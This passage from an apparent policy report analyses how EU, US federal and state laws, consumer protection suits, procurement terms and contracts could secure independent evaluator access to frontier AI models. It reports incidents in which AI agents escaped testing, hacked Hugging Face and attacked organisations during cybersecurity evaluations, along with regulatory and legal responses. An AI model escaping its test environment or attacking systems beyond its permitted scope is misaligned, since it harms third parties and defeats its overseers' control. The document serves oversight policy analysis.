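But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate any model, and it could leave the power unused for a decade if officials were busy or wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. Illinois requires an audit every year, and no official has to order it.

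### Are models in testing covered?

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The AI Office responded in October by sending both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It acted on the advice of a panel of scientific experts that includes Yoshua Bengio. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

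Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition very well.

The Commission's best counter-argument is probably Article 55, which requires providers to assess the risks from a model's development as well as its use. Both companies already sell models in Europe, so they have duties under the Act. The disagreement is about whether those duties cover unreleased models. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

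On this view, the Commission can investigate a model after it escapes but can't insist on examining it beforehand. An evaluator who wants to test a model before release would get little help from the Act itself, although developers that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to some earlier testing.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The unnamed people also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a broader theory than the one the official gave in October. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to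 target American companies, so the Commission's decision would be useful evidence of whether officials will enforce the Act when doing so is politically difficult.

### Laws that changed before they began

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The law would have required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or health care, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to disclose their practices to customers, the public and the state's attorney general. It did not give outsiders access to models. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that businesses using high-risk systems would also have had to assess the systems' impact every year.

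On 9 April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok model, asked a federal court to block Colorado's law. It argued that the law would force the company to change what Grok says and make disclosures against its will, and would regulate AI systems far outside Colorado. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported. The department claimed that the law breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by allowing some discrimination in favour of diversity.

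On 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued and about six weeks before the law was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mainly requires giving people notice. No court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

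The lawsuits probably weren't the only cause. Polis had signed the 2024 law with reservations, and the legislature had already postponed its start from February to June 2026. But opponents were rid of the law without winning in court or getting Congress to act.

The EU has also delayed parts of its AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. It did so partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission did not propose delaying its own powers over general-purpose models, which began on time.

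A statute may therefore be most vulnerable between its signing and the date it takes effect, because nobody has built a business or routine around it and legislators can change it without taking away anything people already have. In Illinois, this period lasts almost 18 months for the audit requirement. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet settled what those are for frontier AI, so companies could ask for a delay on the same ground the Commission gave. The bill drew nearly unanimous support in the legislature, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, which makes a retreat like Colorado's less likely.

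### Washington against state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. They added a ten-year ban on enforcing the state laws to a large budget bill, then offered to shorten the ban to five years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

That November, Trump asked Republicans to try again through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025)). That attempt failed too, and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

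Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can displace a state law, so the president's executive order relied on lawsuits and money. In AP's June report, the White House gave no indication that it had gone to court against a state or withheld any funds. The Justice Department had, however, joined xAI's case in Colorado two months earlier, but its argument there was about diversity policies and would not obviously work against an audit requirement. xAI's own claims, about compelled disclosure and regulation beyond a state's borders, would be a more serious threat to the Illinois law.

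In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. By the end of November no court had ruled on the question.

The administration had more success with bills than with enacted laws. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill died after clearing a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027. In Illinois, where Democrats control the government, the order apparently had no effect. Edly-Allen,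 the sponsor of SB 315, told AP, "we're pretty independent."

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could restrict state AI laws far more than the president can, and the bill most likely to do so also has the strongest access rules. It began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft called for audits every six months and would have established CAISI in law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

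An expiry date removes much of a statute's durability, because the hurdles that normally protect a law from repeal would instead make it hard to renew.

Lawmakers split the draft into 11 bills so that different House committees could handle them, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no expiry date and doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Another of the bills would have to give CAISI a basis in law, and if none passed, a later commerce secretary could still close it.

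The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of inspection. One is a yearly audit, much like Illinois's, that large developers would need, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. The auditor would have a right to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The Illinois text leaves out personnel and systems.

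Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough, including for models used only internally, and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Any security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the report would have to disclose any material limit on what the verifier saw. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This licensing rule addresses Bullock's worry about lenient auditors better than anything in the Illinois law.

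| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | An auditor the company hires | The AI Office or experts it appoints | An auditor the company hires and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier as well |
| What they can see | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Documents, then the model, including source code | Materials, records, staff and systems |
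| From when | Yearly from January 2028 | August 2026, whenever the Commission chooses | Audits within a year of enactment; verifiers within a year of the first usable licence |
| Who enforces | The state's attorney general | The Commission | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for each day |
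| How access could fail without repeal | The attorney general brings no cases | The Commission opens no evaluations | The Under Secretary licenses no verifiers |

The bill's licensing requirement is a serious weakness because the duty to hire a verifier begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with room for new clients. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. An administration that disliked the system could reject every applicant as insufficiently independent, and the duty would never start. Congress could fix this with a default, such as letting developers use any auditor that meets the published criteria if there is no licensed verifier after a year.

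The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the developers who pose catastrophic risks, which would give a court a standard for reviewing those decisions.

Enforcement is better protected, because a state attorney general who opts in could sue a developer for up to $1 million for each day of a violation even if the federal administration did nothing. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop, and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it and settle for a small sum.

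One clause is directly relevant to the June directive against Anthropic. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but an initial order would lapse within 45 days and the company could demand a hearing. No official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground in any other way. Officials who wanted to use export controls again could describe the danger differently, for example as a foreign government gaining access to the model. The clause would therefore limit informal pressure on developers less than it appears to.

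### A ceiling or a floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The ban specifically covers state rules that require developers to give access to models, weights or test results. States could still pass laws that protect children or regulate how businesses use AI.

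The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean that existing laws are protected, or it could refer to any duty beyond the federal ones. The ban on "enforcing" such laws suggests the second reading, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be federalised.

The timing would also create the kind of gap that Khan warned about. If the July text became law on 1 July 2027, the ban on state rules would apply at once, since the bill gives no later date. Illinois's first audits, in January 2028, would then probably never happen. The federal audits could start as late as July 2028, and the licensed reviews later still.

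In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the original draft. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal rules that would leave states the power to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026)). The group included Kwame Raoul, the only official who can enforce SB 315.

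On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would set a federal minimum and override only state laws that protect people less. Politico reported that the new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

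A federal floor would protect the Illinois audit only if the audit counted as the more protective rule, which is not obvious. The federal bill gives inspectors more access and has much higher fines, but Illinois's audits have a fixed start date. If courts compared the laws as a whole, Illinois could lose its audit because the federal law was more protective overall. If they compared them clause by clause, developers might have to satisfy both, which is the patchwork the industry wants to avoid.

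*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a Washington event on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the goal was a harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of EPIC thought Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary conflicts between federal and state law to the courts. Matching those protections would reduce companies' incentive to seek preemption and states' reasons to fear it.

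### What the new Congress could change

Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. Democrats would need four Republican votes to get it through the Senate, and the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

The clearest change is that a ban on state AI laws would now have to pass a House whose leaders oppose it. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would let states set stricter rules. In June he was among the Democrats who said that the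 Obernolte and Trahan draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress is therefore unlikely to override Illinois's audit requirement before January 2029, though a court could still strike it down or the state legislature could repeal it.

Democrats can also get some access without passing a law, because committee majorities can issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. A committee could demand a developer's test reports or the text of the voluntary framework that the White House has kept private since August. The administration might resist in court, but a company would find it harder to refuse. This access would last only as long as the majority, and committee staff are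 not equipped to test a model.

The states may act sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments, so other states could copy the Illinois audit in 2027. If several did, developers would have more reason to support a single federal law, and Democrats could ask for stronger inspections in return.

Trump would still have to sign the bill, or enough Republicans would have to vote to override his veto. The administration's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress to displace state laws that "impose undue burdens" and opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. The bill conflicts with both positions because it sets a federal minimum that states can exceed and creates a new Under Secretary. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities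 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Unless another incident like the Hugging Face one changes the politics, the most likely outcome for 2027 and 2028 is that Congress passes no access law and the state laws stay in force.

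## Laws and contracts that make a voluntary promise enforceable

A legislature can make a developer's promises enforceable without prescribing any tests, by letting the developer write its own safety rules and then holding it to them. California and New York adopted this approach first, without auditors, and the Illinois audit relies on it too. Consumer protection law, government purchasing terms and ordinary contracts can also make a promise binding. The EU has a voluntary code that companies can follow to help show that they comply with its AI Act.

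### The California and New York laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires each developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company uses third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. The law sets no minimum for third-party assessment, so a company that described occasionally hiring a consultant would probably comply.

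When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

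New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks the California law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Earlier drafts included a third-party audit, but the final version omits it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for violations after the first. It also creates a developer-funded office in the state's financial regulator that can write regulations and add publication requirements. No California agency has a comparable power over frameworks.

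### A promise made and then deleted

Suppose a developer covered by both laws promises an independent evaluator at least 14 days with each new frontier model before release, and later regrets it.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Publishes the promise in its framework | It must now keep the promise, though it could have promised less | The same |
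| 1 April | Releases a model after giving the evaluator three days | Up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and up to $1 million more if it misstates the testing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for the misstatement |
| 1 June | Adopts a new framework without the promise | It has until 1 July to publish the text and a justification | The same |
| 10 June | Releases another model with no outside testing | Its release report must disclose that no outside evaluators took part | The same |
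| 1 July | Publishes the new framework and its reasons | The attorney general has no express power to reject a weak reason | The same, though the new office could require more information by regulation |

Neither law settles whether the old framework applies to the release on 10 June. The old framework is still on the company's website, so an attorney general could argue that it still binds the company. The company could reply that a 30-day period for publishing changes makes sense only if changes take effect before publication. A short amendment could settle the question by preventing any change from taking effect until some weeks after the company publishes it.

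Fines are a weak deterrent at this scale. In the earlier example, access cost the developer $30 million per model. Skipping the test at ten releases would save $300 million, while the two states could together fine the company at most $38 million, counting one violation per release in each state. The company could delete the promise without being fined, so a well-advised company would do that before breaking it. The laws also give companies a reason to promise little, because a company that promises 14 days and gives ten is in breach, while one that promises nothing specific is not.

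The two laws make it harder for a company to delete a commitment quietly. OpenAI dropped its commitment to outside access in 2025 without mentioning the change. Today it would have to publish a justification if the change was material, although neither law defines "material".

An attorney general also has to learn of a broken promise before acting on it. The evaluator would know, but may have signed a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, but it doesn't expressly protect an outside evaluator. New York's final law left out whistleblower protections.

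There is little enforcement to judge by. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards the company's framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December.

A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) received in July would fix some of these weaknesses. Each year an outside verifier would report whether the company had followed its framework, where the framework was too vague to check, and whether the company's public statements matched the findings. The state office would set the level of access and, from 2029, accredit the verifiers. Unlike the Illinois attorney general, New York's could read the full report on request. The bill had not passed by December,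 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new session.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) differs from the state laws because a company chooses whether to sign it but does not write the terms. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under the AI Act, a developer can rely on the Code to show that it meets its legal duties until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

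The Code's safety chapter has some of the most detailed terms on outside access. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own testing. Where appropriate, the evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and internal activations, past results, and enough computing power.

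After release, the signatory must give some outside evaluators free access and publish the criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting user data, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office receives any available evaluation reports and a description of the access the evaluators had.

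A signatory can skip outside testing in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on the relevant benchmarks. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify, but a more capable flagship model would not. The other is when the company can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, for example a public call lasting 20 business days. It then only has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Companies could use this exemption often, since few evaluators are qualified and releases are frequent.

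If the developer in the example had signed the Code, the Code would still have required outside testing after the developer deleted its own promise. The AI Office would also have received the new framework and a log explaining the changes by 8 June, two days before the second release. That would have given officials time to ask questions, though probably not to stop the release.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since the Act requires developers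 to evaluate their models but does not expressly require outside evaluation, Meta could argue that its own tests are enough, as could a signatory that withdrew.

The Commission has begun to ask about this part of the Code. On 29 August 2026 its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, and one set covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Nemko Digital, a certification company, reports that the questions concern the access evaluators get and what companies do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission has not named the recipients and has not yet fined anyone over outside testing. The AI Office has said it prefers to check compliance through informal dialogue with companies.

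### Consumer protection law

The federal government and every American state ban deceptive business practices. The FTC built much of its privacy enforcement on the federal ban. No general federal law required companies to publish privacy policies, but when a company published one and broke it, the FTC treated that as deception.

A 2004 privacy case is the closest precedent for a deleted promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and rented the data out. The FTC objected to the company applying the new policy to people who had handed over their data under the old one, and Gateway settled. An AI developer would similarly find it harder to defend cancelling a promised test if customers had already bought a product because of that promise. But if it openly ended outside testing for future models,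 it would probably deceive nobody.

Most consumers have never heard of the evaluators. The FTC has to show that a misleading statement would matter to customers' decisions. That would be easier to show for a bank that bought a model because of its outside testing than for someone who uses a free chatbot.

California is now testing how far this kind of law reaches. On 16 November 2026, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Bonta sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). News reports mention no separate claim under SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, which could include a breach of SB 53.

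Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

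The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 reported losses of control once, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total. If it counted every Californian who relied on a misleading statement, a million users would bring the figure to $2.5 billion for each defendant. California courts have some freedom in how they count violations, so this law could cost defendants much more than SB 53.

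The suit may also lead to outside access. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that a judge could order better monitoring, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could give a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it accepts third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to grant access it may never have promised in order to continue that work.

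The main advantage of deception law is that many authorities can enforce it. Fifteen states have jointly demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records, and the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation. A company would have to satisfy all of them, whereas only one office enforces SB 53.

### Conditions in government purchasing

A government can make outside testing a condition of buying a model. The contract might require the developer to give an independent evaluator 14 days to test any model before offering it to the agency. No legislature has to vote on this, and the developer can refuse only by giving up the sale. But the condition covers only the models the government buys, and testing could start just before the agency gets the model.

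The US government has used purchasing terms for other aims. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met what he called "unbiased AI principles", and to write those principles into their contracts. A president who favoured outside testing could likewise require contracts to give evaluators access, and a successor could drop that requirement as contracts came up for renewal.

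A contractor that billed the government after certifying testing that never took place could face a claim under the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Such suits would partly make up for an agency's failure to check, although the Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss them.

Federal purchasing could also weaken the state laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If the Defense Department bought a model on terms that barred anyone else from testing it, California probably couldn't punish the developer for breaking a promise to let an evaluator in. New York's act has no such clause, though a developer there might still argue that federal law protects it.

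### Contracts with the evaluator

An evaluator usually cannot sue to enforce a promise on a developer's website, because the evaluator gave nothing in return. Under a signed contract, the developer provides access, the evaluator provides testing, and either can go to court if the other breaks the agreement.

The notice period determines how long the contract protects the evaluator's access once the developer wants to end it. If the developer releases a model every two months, 30 days' notice protects access to at most one more model. Twelve months' notice would protect access to about six, and a year might be long enough for a competitive panic to pass or a new chief executive to settle in.

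Funding needs similar protection, since a developer that pays year by year can underfund the testing without breaking any term. It could instead pay for the whole notice period in advance, into a fund that someone else controls. The contract should also specify the depth of access and when the evaluator may publish. The Code's ban on retaliation and its 30-day limit on delaying publication would be good terms to copy.

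Remedies are harder to design. A court normally compensates an evaluator for its own loss, which might be a modest fee, but not for the public's loss from an untested model. The parties can agree on a fixed sum for each missed test, but American courts won't enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely loss. A judge could instead order the developer to provide access, though perhaps not within a 14-day window. An arbitrator the parties chose in advance could probably decide faster.

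Evaluators may also be reluctant to sue. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and if an evaluator sued one, that developer and its rivals might never hire it again. The contract could therefore let someone with less to lose enforce it, such as the charity that funds the testing. There is no public record of an evaluator suing a frontier developer over access.

A contract would not have protected the British institute from the June export directive, because a legal prohibition normally excuses a party from its contractual obligations. It could have helped against the White House's September request, because a developer that withheld a model at an official's request would usually be in breach unless the contract made an exception. But Britain's memoranda with developers are not binding, so the institute could not have relied on them.

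Regulators sometimes get binding terms when a company needs their approval. California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed such an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 when he cleared its restructuring, and it included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. That committee doesn't give outsiders access, but a regulator with the same leverage could ask for an outside evaluator's right to test the models.

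### Whether each route lasts

| Route | A new government | A developer that changes its mind | A passive enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Survives a new president unless Congress preempts it; a new state attorney general could stop bringing cases | Fails, though the developer must publish its reasons | Fails, because nobody else can seek the penalties |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably survives, but a later technical standard could be weaker | Partly survives, because the AI Act still applies to a company that withdraws | Survives only on paper |
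| Deception law | Survives, because many states can sue | Catches hidden changes but not open ones | Survives if any one state acts |
| Purchasing conditions | Fails as contracts come up for renewal | Lasts until the contract ends | Partly survives through whistleblowers |
| Evaluator contract | Survives unless a government forbids the access | Lasts until the notice period ends | Depends on whether the evaluator, or someone else with the right, will sue |

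A developer could combine these routes by signing a contract with a 12-month notice period and describing it in its framework. Skipping a test would then breach the contract and both state laws. If the developer deleted the description, it would have to publish a justification, and the contract would stay in force. The evaluator and the attorneys general could each take action, which would help if the evaluator was afraid to sue or the attorneys general did nothing. Few developers are likely to accept all this unprompted, so the best time to ask is probably when a developer wants something in return, such as a large contract or a regulator's approval.
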